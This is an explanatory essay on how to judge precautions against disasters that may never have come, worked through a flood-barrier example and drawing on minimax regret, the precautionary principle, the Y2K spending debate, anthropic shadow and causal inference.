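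Savage suggested a similar calculation for groups whose members disagree about the odds. The group would choose the option that no member thinks is a large mistake. He acknowledged that this is "flagrantly undemocratic", since it ignores how many people hold each opinion. One engineer who said 30% would count for as much as ninety-nine who said 1%. So a council that uses a range still has to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to include.

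Savage was willing to use minimax regret when the largest regret was small compared with what other serious options put at risk, and when the states that made those options look bad were at least somewhat credible. The 2 million barrier seems to meet both conditions. When the barrier costs 60 million, neither building it nor doing nothing meets both, because the town could regret either choice by tens of millions. In such cases it would be better to look for more evidence or a cheaper option than to rely on the rule.

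### How an unused option can change the answer

The most famous technical objection is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if nobody takes the new one. The council should turn down the 60 million barrier, but suppose another firm offers to dig a basin for 75 million. The basin would catch all the floodwater, which the town could then sell for 45 million. Its net cost would be 30 million if the river flooded and 75 million if it did not.

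| | Cost if the river floods | Cost if it doesn't | Regret if the river floods | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| **Barrier** | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| **Basin** | 30 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

The council should now hire the barrier, although neither its price nor the cost of doing nothing has changed. With the basin as an option, the council would regret doing nothing more if a flood came, because the town could have gotten through it so cheaply. Savage compared this kind of reversal to switching your order from chicken to duck because the butcher also has geese.

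A more serious problem is that minimax regret picks the barrier even though no probability of a flood would make it the cheapest option on average. Doing nothing is cheaper than the barrier if the chance of a flood is below 60%, and the basin is cheaper than the barrier if the chance is above a third. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three scenarios in which minimax regret similarly picks an option that no set of probabilities would support. The council could avoid this result by tossing a suitably weighted coin between the basin and doing nothing, as Savage's version of the rule allows, but it might find that hard to justify to the residents.

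People can also exploit the rule. The barrier firm could propose the basin, with no hope of selling it, to win the contract for the barrier. This is a practical concern, since Anderson and Zachary report that Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to decide which network projects to start. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any regret-based rule that avoids such reversals amounts to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities, so it doesn't let a planner do without them.

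The statistician Herman Chernoff considered the reversals a very serious defect in 1954. Manski answers that this kind of consistency has no value in itself and matters only if breaking it leads to worse results. He notes that a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some.

*Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every state can't change the ranking. The basin changed the ranking only because it would be the best option in a flood. Manski's reply seems good enough for a planner who has a complete list of genuine options, but less so when bidders write the list.

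### Minimax regret in climate policy

Economists have nevertheless applied the rule to large precautions. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) used it in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* to choose how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They treated each of six climate models as possibly correct, because climate scientists have several credible models and no agreed way to weight them. They did the same with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year, which set how much less a future cost counts than a present one. Economists disagree about the right rate partly because they disagree about what we owe to later generations.

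This gave 42 possible combinations. For each, DeCanio and colleagues worked out the schedule of emission cuts that would minimise the combined cost of the cuts and climate damage. They added a policy of making no cuts and calculated the regret of all 43 policies under every combination. The results pointed to a discount rate of 2%, a fairly low rate that favours early action. For most of the weights they tried for costs and damages, the chosen policy kept warming below 2°C relative to 1900–10.

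A planner who followed that policy wouldn't have to claim that the most alarming model was right. If warming turned out to be mild, critics would still have to show that the regret calculation was wrong or that its list of possibilities was unreasonable.

The second criticism has some force. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, acknowledges that the study left out uncertainty about future emissions without new policies, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage warming does. The study also measured welfare by world output, ignoring how that output is divided among people. The case for minimax regret here is that anyone can inspect the assumptions and the planner has to count the costs of both acting and waiting.

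### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is better known than minimax regret but much less precise. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, describes it as the idea that regulators should protect people against potential harms even when the causes are uncertain and nobody knows whether the harms are likely. Weaker versions only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. For example, governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the possible risk.

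Hans Jonas gave the precautionary principle much of its philosophical basis in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when an undertaking could end in catastrophe, we should give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one. Long-range forecasts of what a technology will do are unreliable, and a society that has come to depend on a technology may not be free to abandon it. In small matters we can accept many failures for the sake of an occasional success, but even one failure may be too many if it could be catastrophic. Jonas also thought that people may gamble only with what is theirs, and so may not gamble with the existence of humanity.

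Jonas defended alarmists by arguing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", as quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books. On this view, we should judge a warning by whether it was worth heeding.

That seems right, but it depends on how much it costs to heed the alarm. With the 2 million barrier, heeding a false alarm wastes far less than ignoring a true one would lose, so the alarmist deserves some patience. With the 60 million barrier, heeding a false alarm is the more expensive mistake. Jonas's argument is therefore strongest for threats to human survival, where hardly any precaution could be as bad as the harm, and it gives little support to someone who warns of an ordinary flood.

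The best-known objection is that precautions carry risks too. The barrier might push water onto a village downstream, and the money might otherwise have paid for an ambulance. If the council may not create a risk until someone proves it harmless, it may neither build the barrier nor leave the town unprotected. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) concludes that the strong principle forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. He argues that people think it gives them guidance only because they overlook some of the risks.

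This refutes the strong principle if we apply it to every risk, but it is a weaker objection to narrower versions. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* accepts that it can be sensible to pay for protection against a small chance of complete disaster, as a kind of insurance, and *Laws of Fear* proposes a limited principle for catastrophes. Defenders can also reply that a planner should compare the risks on both sides, which minimax regret does. Suppose the barrier would cause 10 million of damage downstream in a flood. Hiring it for 2 million would still be the better option in that case, by 88 million instead of 98 million, and the council would still waste at most 2 million. The council should therefore hire the barrier, though it would have good reason to compensate the village.

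### Steps that cannot be undone

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, made the argument from irreversible damage more precise. They showed that it can be worth delaying an irreversible step if we expect to learn more. The benefit of being able to use the new information is an option value, and a planner who compares only acting now with never acting will miss it.

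Suppose a developer offers the town 10 million for a marsh and will drain it. There is one chance in five that the marsh holds back floodwater, in which case draining it would lead to 40 million in damage. Selling now has an expected gain of 2 million, the price minus 8 million in expected damage, so it looks better than refusing. But a survey will show within a year whether the marsh holds back floodwater, and the developer would still pay 9 million then. If the town waits and sells only if the survey shows that the marsh is not needed, its expected gain is four-fifths of 9 million, or 7.2 million.

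That calculation uses probabilities, but the town could reach the same conclusion without them by comparing the largest possible regret from each choice: 30 million from selling now, 10 million from never selling and 1 million from waiting.

Irreversibility can also count against a precaution. A permanent flood wall is hard to undo, since the town can't get its money back if the river proves harmless. If engineers will soon understand how the burned hills shed rain, the council may do better to rent the barrier for another season than to build the wall. Option value favours renting because the council can still build the wall later.

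DeCanio and colleagues leave out how decisions open or close later options, because their planner fixes the whole path of emission cuts at the start and never revises it. Anderson and Zachary also set this aside.

The argument for waiting also fails if no one learns anything in the meantime. A council that rents the barrier while its engineers measure the runoff is using the time to find out whether the town needs a wall. If it rents the barrier every year and notes only that the streets stayed dry, it will face the same decision each autumn with no better evidence.

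## The view that claims of prevention earn no credit without evidence

In an old joke, a man on a train keeps throwing powder out of the window to keep tigers away. When another passenger objects that there are no tigers for thousands of miles, the man takes this as proof that the powder works.

Sceptics hear the same argument when the council points to the dry streets and says the barrier saved the town. They object to the council taking credit for stopping a flood without evidence that one was coming, though they need not think hiring the barrier was a mistake. They also have reasons to distrust people who issue warnings.

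### A claim that no season could refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he complained that Alfred Adler's psychology could explain any behaviour. In Adler's account, a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it and a man who gave his life trying to save the child both had feelings of inferiority. The first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue.

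A council can defend its barrier in much the same way. If the streets stay dry, it can say the barrier worked. If some water gets in, it can say the flood would have been worse without the barrier. Either statement may be true, but if the council would make one or the other whatever happened, residents can't learn from it what the river would have done without the barrier.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo developed Popper's idea into a theory of severe testing. In her account, we have good evidence for a claim only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed it as false if it were false. We can't learn who studied from an exam that everyone passes whether or not they studied. Suppose the council's claim is false because the river was never going to rise. The streets would still have been dry, so checking them could not have exposed the error.

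"The barrier worked" combines two claims: that the barrier can hold back a flood, and that a flood came. The council can test the first claim severely by pumping water against the barrier. Vaccine trials do something similar, though they can't show whether a particular vaccinated person was ever exposed to the virus. The council could test the second claim, and risk being wrong, by announcing before the season which upstream gauge reading would mean a flood and promising to admit that the barrier wasn't needed if the river stayed below that level.

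The same standard applies to the residents' claim that they never needed the barrier, since the streets would have been dry whether or not they were right. Without a gauge or some other evidence, both sides should say that they don't know. The lack of a test doesn't make either claim false. Popper's criterion separates theories that we can test from theories that we can't, and some theories that we can't test may be true.

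The council can still defend the barrier as a good bet, even if nobody can test the claim that it worked. The man on the train is ridiculous because he had no reason to expect tigers or to think that powder repels them. A villager in the Sundarbans, where tigers do kill people, might build a fence and see no tigers all year. Building the fence would be reasonable even though the villager couldn't prove that it had kept a tiger out.

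### Who gets the blame

Before 2000, the economist John Quiggin was one of the few regular commentators in Australia who doubted that the millennium bug justified the money spent on it. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) explains why so few people inside large organisations said the same. A manager who wanted to "fix on failure", mending systems only as they broke, stood to gain little by being right and would be blamed if something important failed, whether or not the date fault had caused it. Someone who urged a full repair ran hardly any risk, because a quiet New Year "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program."

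The threat of lawsuits made this worse, especially in the United States. Jurors there had shown little sympathy for organisations that knowingly ran a small risk. They could easily understand the date fault and would learn that a complete repair had been possible, though expensive. Nobody seems to have been sued for repairing too much, but Quiggin thought that if an organisation skipped the repair and its systems then failed, anyone who sued it was virtually certain to win.

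Quiggin doubts that lobbying by the repair industry explains the spending, since the industry mostly amplified an existing worry. The bigger problem was that a sceptic who turned out to be wrong would face the consequences alone, while everyone would share the savings if the sceptic was right.

This is a good reason to expect bias, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Suppose the river town will sack its engineer if it floods without a barrier, but will never punish her for hiring a barrier needlessly. She has reason to recommend the barrier whether the chance of a flood is 5% or one in 10,000, so the residents learn almost nothing about the risk from her recommendation. They should set it aside and look at the flood records, which may still support 5%, rather than conclude that the chance must be low.

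Quiggin did look at other evidence. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of the failures would occur during 1999, yet nobody reported a critical system failing that year, even though some poorly prepared organisations had already started their 2000 financial year. Quiggin also compared countries that had spent heavily with those that had not. The case against the repairs depends much more on evidence like this, which could have supported them, than on who would have taken the blame.

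Some imbalance in blame is also appropriate. Going without a barrier that the town needs costs it 98 million more than necessary, while hiring one it doesn't need wastes 2 million. If the engineer expected blame in that proportion, 49 to 1, she would recommend the barrier whenever the chance of a flood was above 2%, the break-even probability. The town can't tell which barriers it didn't need, but it could get the same result without knowing, by holding her responsible for the 2 million every time she hires a barrier and for the 100 million whenever an unprotected town floods. In Quiggin's account of the millennium bug, the people who recommended the repairs were hardly held responsible for the cost.

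Fear of blame can also lead officials to take too little precaution. A councillor who raises taxes to build a flood barrier annoys voters this year, but the flood may not come until someone else holds the seat. Tabarrok used incentives of this sort to explain why governments prepare too little for pandemics. Anyone who argues from incentives therefore has to check whether they encouraged too much precaution or too little in the case at hand.

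One of Quiggin's remedies is an official sceptic, modelled on the Devil's Advocate, who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. According to Quiggin, Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century combined. This suggests that the office had been an obstacle to sainthood, but not that it stopped the right candidates. With an official sceptic, the river town would probably hire fewer barriers and go without some that it needed. Quiggin thinks an official sceptic probably would not have prevented the overspending on the millennium bug, but might have reduced it.

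### The record of past alarms

The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that people exaggerate threats, for example in *Overblown* (2006), a book about terrorism. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) lists failed alarms. After the First World War, in which chemical weapons were used, a British prime minister and others warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close, and the diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union as certain as anything in the world. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau predicted a nuclear world war and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." Later alarms concerned Japan, China and terrorism. If so many eminent people were wrong, it seems reasonable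 to discount the next warning.

Mueller now criticizes the fear that artificial intelligence has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. If people are still here by then, Mueller jokes, the alarmists can say they were "90 percent right". The political writer Michael Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, likens the same fear to the reaction to Covid-19 and argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threats from AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a reason to expect false alarms: frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones. Mueller is right that ten years of survival couldn't refute a 10% forecast, but it couldn't show that the forecast was too high either. Lind's comparison supports the argument from past alarms only if the response to Covid-19 was an overreaction, which people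 still dispute.

The record does count against forecasters like Morgenthau, who said that disaster would come whatever anyone did. But most warnings are about what will happen if nobody acts, so judging them requires knowing whether anybody did. Suppose the river town has received twenty flood warnings and has never flooded. The warnings look poor if the town ignored them all, but if it hired the barrier every time, the absence of floods is no evidence against any of them.

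Mueller's list doesn't separate warnings that people ignored from warnings that they heeded. Governments responded to the danger of nuclear war by building weapons to deter an attack, negotiating limits on them and setting up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Whether any of this prevented a war is the same kind of question as whether the barrier prevented a flood. Mueller quotes with approval a newspaper's view that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint prevented a nuclear war, the people who called for restraint were not raising a false alarm.

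It is also easy to list cases that point the other way. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, note that for most of the cases in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series of reports from the European Environment Agency, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Mueller chose alarms that came to nothing, while the reports mostly cover warnings that people should have heeded. We can't learn from either collection how often warnings are right. To find out, someone would have to record warnings when people issue them, before knowing the outcomes, and note which ones led to action.

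Even an accurate rate of false alarms would not show whether people worry too much. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why the body so often produces pain, vomiting or anxiety when there is no danger. These responses usually do little harm compared with failing to respond to a real threat, so a well-adjusted system will give many false alarms. Similarly, a sensible town will often hire a barrier it turns out not to need. Nesse adds that better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety, so a town tired of false alarms may do better to buy a good gauge than to ignore warnings.

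### Disasters that would leave nobody to record them

No list of past alarms could include a correct warning of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a blog post, describes two imaginary civilisations that face the same risk from asteroids. One pays to detect and deflect them, while the other does nothing. As long as no asteroid hits, both conclude that their strategy is working. If an asteroid does hit the second civilisation, nobody survives to learn that the strategy failed. A civilisation that neglects the risk can therefore believe its strategy is more successful than it is.

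Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. Suppose that each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. A period then has a 50% chance of being quiet and a 5% chance of bringing an eruption that people survive. Survivors who studied the rocks would therefore find eruptions in about 9% of periods, although the true chance was 50%. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already defined an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure this kind of bias.

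If every eruption killed everyone, people alive today would find none in their past, however common eruptions were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made the same point about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), and looked for evidence that didn't rely on the Earth's survival. They reasoned that if such disasters were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours did.

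If this is right, Mueller's argument can't be extended to extinction. "No warning of extinction has ever come true" would be correct whenever anyone was alive to say it, so it might seem to be no better evidence than the dry streets.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic about eruptions but rejects the conclusion. If eruptions had a 50% chance in each period, humanity would have only a 55% chance of surviving each period, and about one chance in 700 of surviving eleven. Humanity's long survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rarer than that.

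Comparing two hypotheses illustrates Thomas's point. Suppose the rocks show one eruption in eleven periods. That record, survival included, is about 72 times more probable if the chance of an eruption is one in eleven than if it is one in two. One head in eleven coin tosses would give exactly the same ratio between those two chances of heads. The one in ten chance of surviving the eruption doesn't affect the ratio because it is the same under both hypotheses. Survivors with a long enough record can therefore treat the frequency they observe as roughly accurate.

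Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. Jill could have seen humanity die out, while Jack, a human, could not have. Yet they know the same things about the Earth's eruptions, so it would be odd for them to reach different conclusions. Their conclusions should depend on what the evidence supports, even though Jack could not have had different evidence. Someone who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes learns little about small fish by catching only large ones. But if she knows the maker designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish.

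Other critics agree with Thomas. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that estimates of catastrophic risk should not take the effect into account, though it describes itself as extremely uncertain. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that there is no such effect under either of two leading rules for reasoning about one's own place among observers, even though the rules often give different answers. Thomas acknowledges that the argument depends on a contested view about when our beliefs should match the known chances. Still, the critics seem to have the better case, at least for dangers whose rate has stayed the same.

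This restores part of the sceptics' argument. Surviving a danger that nobody guarded against is much less likely if the danger was great, which isn't true of a dry season behind a barrier. If humanity had ignored ten separate warnings of a 50% chance of extinction, and the warnings were accurate, it would have had less than one chance in a thousand of surviving. Its survival would be good evidence that such warnings are exaggerated. But if each warning had been of a 1% chance, humanity would have survived all ten about 90% of the time even if the warnings were accurate, so its survival would be very weak evidence against them.

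Most of the disasters on Mueller's list would probably have left survivors. Commenters on *we live in the luckiest timeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to explaining past escapes by survivorship bias. One of them argued that even a full nuclear war would be very unlikely to kill everyone. For such dangers, the more serious problem with the list is still that it mixes warnings people heeded with warnings they ignored.

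### Who should have to prove what

The sceptics are right that a councillor who campaigns as the person who saved the town from a flood should have some evidence that it would otherwise have flooded. But a resident who says the councillor wasted 2 million on a barrier against a river that was never going to rise needs evidence too. If neither has any, they can still argue about whether the barrier was worth building given the risk.

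Deciding what to do next season is different, because the town will either have a barrier or not, and going without one while waiting for proof is also a gamble. A council that refused to act until it was 95% sure of a flood would nearly always leave the town unprotected, even when the barrier was well worth its price. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that an exposure causes harm. Those scientists may be right to wait before calling the link established, since other researchers will build on it. But an official deciding whether people will go on being exposed this year also has to consider the harm that waiting could do to them.

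How much evidence a precaution needs therefore depends on how bad each error would be. For the 2 million barrier, supporters only have to show a flood risk above 2%, so it is mostly up to opponents to explain why the risk is lower. If the barrier cost 60 million, supporters would have to show a risk above 60%, and a few alarming stories about the river shouldn't be enough. A rule that always puts the burden of proof on the same side will be wrong in one of these cases.

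The people who spend the money should have to keep records, because they can usually do it most cheaply. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the millennium bug. Quiggin complains that the official account was a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits, and argues that preventive programmes particularly need to be evaluated afterwards. For the river town, an upstream gauge would cost very little compared with the barrier. A council that chose not to install one deserves less benefit of the doubt when residents ask what their 2 million achieved.

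## The view that the missing outcome can be estimated

The sceptics want evidence that a flood was coming. Doctors face the same demand when a treated patient recovers, since the patient might have recovered anyway. Statisticians have developed several ways to estimate the unseen outcome, which can often show how much good a precaution does on average but seldom whether it helped in a particular case.

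### Two outcomes, one of them missing

The potential-outcomes account goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman, in 1923, and Donald Rubin, in 1974. It gives every case one outcome for each option. The river town has one outcome for this season with the barrier and another without it, and the barrier's effect is the difference between them. People can observe only the outcome of the option the council chooses. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

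One can treat the unseen outcome as missing data. In an example from *Problem of causal inference*, a section of an online textbook, a patient called Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. With the new surgery she would have died after one year, but her doctors never learn this, so they lack at least half of the information they need to work out the effect on her.

Holland stressed the word "observe". We can't observe both outcomes, but we may still know something about the one we missed. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is usually sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That confidence depends on assuming that the light doesn't come on by itself, and it would be misplaced if the light had been flickering all evening.

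Laboratory scientists often make a similar assumption, that a piece of equipment will behave today as it did yesterday, or that two carefully prepared samples are alike. This is harder to believe of rivers, because last season had different weather and the next village stands on a different bend. The alternative is to estimate an average over many cases instead of the missing outcome in a single case.

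### What can stand in for it

Suppose a river authority has 100 of the cheaper barriers, which stop four floods in five, and 200 towns want one. If the authority chooses the towns by lot, the protected towns should be much like the others except for the barrier, so the unprotected towns show roughly what would have happened to the protected ones without barriers. In a typical season, five of the unprotected towns flood and one of the protected towns does, so the barriers prevented about four floods.

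If the barriers are not assigned by lot, the comparison can mislead. An authority that sent its barriers to the towns in most danger might cut their flood rate from 5% to 1%, but if the safer towns also flooded at a rate of 1% without barriers, the barriers would look useless. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as height above the river, but they must then assume that no unmeasured difference matters.

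In a natural experiment, an accident rather than a drawing of lots decides which towns get the precaution. For example, a strike at one depot might leave half of the towns without barriers. Comparing the two groups is fair if the strike had nothing to do with the danger and affected flooding only by stopping deliveries. If the strike also kept the pump crews at home, their absence could have caused some of the flooding in the unprotected towns.

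When only one town has a barrier, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of unprotected places that closely matched the town before it had the barrier. Suppose that in past seasons the depth of water in the town's cellars was always close to 60% of the depth in one upstream town plus 40% of the depth in another. This season those two towns recorded 1 metre and half a metre, so the estimated depth in the town's cellars without the barrier is 80 centimetres. The method assumes that the old relationship would have continued if the council had not hired the barrier.

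Engineers can also simulate the season without the barrier by running a model of the hills and the river with the rain that actually fell. Epidemiologists estimate deaths without a lockdown in much the same way. The model has to be accurate for conditions that nobody observed, and if it was fitted to dry seasons, its flood estimates will rest on the least data.

Comparisons between towns also assume that one town's barrier doesn't affect flooding in the others. If it pushes water downstream, the neighbouring towns will flood more often and the barrier will look more effective than it is.

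Holland thought the assumptions behind causal claims were usually untestable. That is strictly true, but some are easier to check than others. A synthetic control that failed to match the town in the seasons before the barrier was built deserves little trust, and so does a simulation that misses the floods in towns without a barrier. Nobody can run such a check for the season being estimated, but if a method passes many of them elsewhere, that is a good reason to believe its estimate.

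### From the average to this season

The lottery for barriers shows that they work, but not which towns they saved. Of the 100 protected towns, 99 stayed dry, and about four of those would otherwise have flooded. A mayor of one of the 99 who tells voters the barrier saved their town has about a 4% chance of being right.

This is the probability of prevention: the chance that harm would have occurred without the precaution, given that the town took it and no harm came. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a general version, the "probability of necessity", in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2013, first published in 2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, then worked out what data can reveal about it. Let *p*₀ be the rate of harm without the precaution and *p*₁ the rate with it. If the precaution never causes the harm, the share of all cases in which it prevents harm is *p*₀ − *p*₁. The share in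 which no harm comes to those who took it is 1 − *p*₁. The probability of prevention is therefore

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₁).

For the cheaper barrier, this is 4% divided by 99%, or about 4.0%.

However, a barrier might occasionally cause a flood by trapping rainwater that would have drained into the river. The two flood rates don't rule this out. They are consistent with either of these extremes and with anything in between.

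| Towns in every 100 that would flood | If the barrier never causes a flood | If it causes as many as the rates allow |
|---|---|---|
| **Only without the barrier** | 4 | 5 |
| **With or without it** | 1 | 0 |
| **Only with the barrier** | 0 | 1 |
| **In neither case** | 95 | 94 |

Both columns have five floods without barriers and one with them, but in the second the barriers saved five of the 99 dry towns, so the probability of prevention is about 5.1%. In general, the lower bound is the formula above, or zero if the precaution makes harm more likely. The upper bound is *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₁), or 100% if that is smaller. Tian and Pearl proved that the two rates alone cannot narrow these bounds. The rates must also come from a fair comparison, such as one that assigns barriers by lot. For the full barrier, which lets no flood through, both bounds equal *p*₀, or 5%.

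A precaution can therefore be well worth its price even if it almost certainly averted nothing this time. Together, the 100 towns spent 50 million on barriers and avoided about 400 million in damage, but any given town probably spent its half million without avoiding any damage.

A council that does nothing is much more likely to deserve blame than one that builds the barrier is to deserve credit. The barrier would have saved at least four of the five unprotected towns that flooded, so a flooded resident who blames the missing barrier has at least an 80% chance of being right. The council that built the barrier has only a 4% claim to credit.

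Courts often ask whether a cause was "more probable than not". A council trying to show that its barrier prevented a flood would nearly always fail that test. If the barrier never causes floods, the probability that it prevented one can exceed one half only if the chance of a flood without it was above one half, and most sensible precautions guard against less likely harms. For most good precautions, then, average rates alone can't meet this standard of proof.

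Evidence about the particular season can change the figure a great deal. Suppose that in seasons when the upstream gauge reached this year's level, 60 of every 100 unprotected towns flooded. The probability that the full barrier prevented a flood is then 60% instead of 5%. Both figures are correct given the information they are based on, but the residents should prefer the one based on the gauge reading.

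Data on people's own choices can also help estimate the missing outcome. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a Mr A, who took a drug and died. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients who got the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. Those rates alone might suggest a 12.5% chance that the drug killed him. But when patients chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users died, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. The deaths among non-users come to 14 per 1,000 patients overall, the same as the total expected from the experiment if nobody took the drug. So none of the users would have died without it, and the drug must have killed Mr A.

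Tian and Pearl admit they contrived these numbers. Still, councils may know things about their own rivers that aren't in the flood records, and their decisions to hire barriers or go without may reveal some of this knowledge. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens Tian and Pearl's bounds using incomplete knowledge of what causes what.

### Whether there is a fact to estimate

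These calculations assume that each dry town either would have flooded without its barrier or would not have. It isn't obvious what makes either claim true, since the season it describes never happened.

Most philosophers start from the accounts of Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). Roughly, as Hájek puts it in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. To judge whether the town would have flooded, we imagine a world like ours up to the council's vote, in which the vote goes the other way and the same rain falls. If that much rain puts the river over its banks there, the town would have flooded, whether or not anyone can find out.

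This seems right for a river, because the vote doesn't affect the weather and the rain really fell. It works less well when the missing outcome depends on chance. Stalnaker imagined two people arguing about a coin. If they tossed it and a thief stole it before they could look, one of them is right about how it landed. But if the thief stole it before the toss, and they argue about how it *would* have landed, there seems to be no fact that makes either of them right.

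In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek goes further and says that both are wrong. If the coin might have landed tails, then it isn't true that it would have landed heads. Lewis also treated "it would" and "it might not" as contradictory, and it does sound odd to say that the coin might land tails but would land heads. Hájek thinks the same holds however small the chance of tails. Modern physics seems to leave a tiny chance of nearly anything, including that someone who jumps won't come down. So even "if I jumped, I would come down" is false, and so are most counterfactuals people use.

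One could reply that an outcome *would* happen if its chance is high enough. Hájek answers with a coin that has a one in a million chance of landing tails. If the high chance of heads makes it true that a toss would land heads, the same is true of each toss in a series of 100 million, so all of them would land heads. But a series that long would include 100 tails on average, and the chance of getting none is practically zero. Another reply is that worlds in which jumpers float away are too strange to be among the most similar to ours. Hájek objects that this amounts to denying that the strange thing might happen, even though, according to physics, it might.

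If Hájek is right, and some chance remained either way, the councillor who says the town would have flooded and the resident who says it would have stayed dry are both wrong. Hájek accepts that many false counterfactuals have true counterparts about chances, such as "if I jumped, I would very probably come down", and thinks that people who drop the "probably" are making a harmless rounding error. "Without the barrier, the town would have had a 5% chance of flooding" can be true in the same way, and the council needs only that chance to apply the break-even rule. But rounding 5% down to "would have stayed dry" would not be harmless.

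The estimates also hold if the outcomes depend on chance. Gelman and Mikhaeil, in *Russian roulette* (2024), replace the two fixed outcomes with two chances, and *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) extends Pearl's theory to cases where causes don't fully determine their effects. If separate chances govern the season with the cheaper barrier and the season without it, like spins of two different revolvers, staying dry with the barrier gives no information about what would have happened without it. The probability of prevention is then exactly 5%, which lies between the bounds of 4.0% and 5.1%.

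A more practical difficulty is vagueness. Hájek points out that a coin dropped feebly from an inch above the ground may not have an even chance of landing heads, so "if someone tossed the coin" is too vague to determine the chance. "Without the barrier" is just as vague, because the council might have done nothing, piled up sandbags or hired the cheaper barrier, and each would have led to a different chance of a flood. People who disagree about whether a precaution was needed may simply have different alternatives in mind.

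### Whether decisions need the missing outcome

Flood rates with and without a barrier are enough to calculate its expected value. Some researchers think a good decision-maker should also care about who would have been better off if the decision had been different.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, but the second kills some patients who would have lived without it, and they make up 10% of everyone treated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer the first treatment, and that a computer program using only survival rates can't distinguish between the two.

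Barriers can differ in the same way. One barrier lets a fifth of floods through. Another stops every flood from the river but, in one season in a hundred, traps rainwater in a town that would have stayed dry. Both leave a 1% chance of a flood, and they match the two columns of the table. A council that especially dislikes causing floods has a reason to choose the first barrier, even though the second prevents more floods.

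Richens and colleagues define an action's harm as how much worse off it leaves someone than a default action would have, and its benefit as how much better off. The average benefit minus the average harm always equals the gain in expected value. If the default is doing nothing, the full barrier leaves the town 98 million better off in 5% of seasons and 2 million worse off in the rest. The average benefit is therefore 4.9 million and the average harm 1.9 million, so the gain is 3 million, as before.

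They then allow harm to count for more than benefit. Some residents may feel something similar about the barrier, that wasting public money is worse than failing to save it. If harm counts three times as much, the 1.9 million becomes 5.7 million, which exceeds the average benefit of 4.9 million, and the council should not hire the barrier. But suppose the town has always hired one, so that hiring is the default. Going without it now does an average harm of 4.9 million, for a benefit of only 1.9 million, so the council should keep it. With the same values and the same river, the council would refuse to start hiring a barrier but would also refuse to stop. A doctor may have good reasons to take leaving the patient untreated as the default, but it is hard to see why a barrier should be worth its rent only if the town already hires one.

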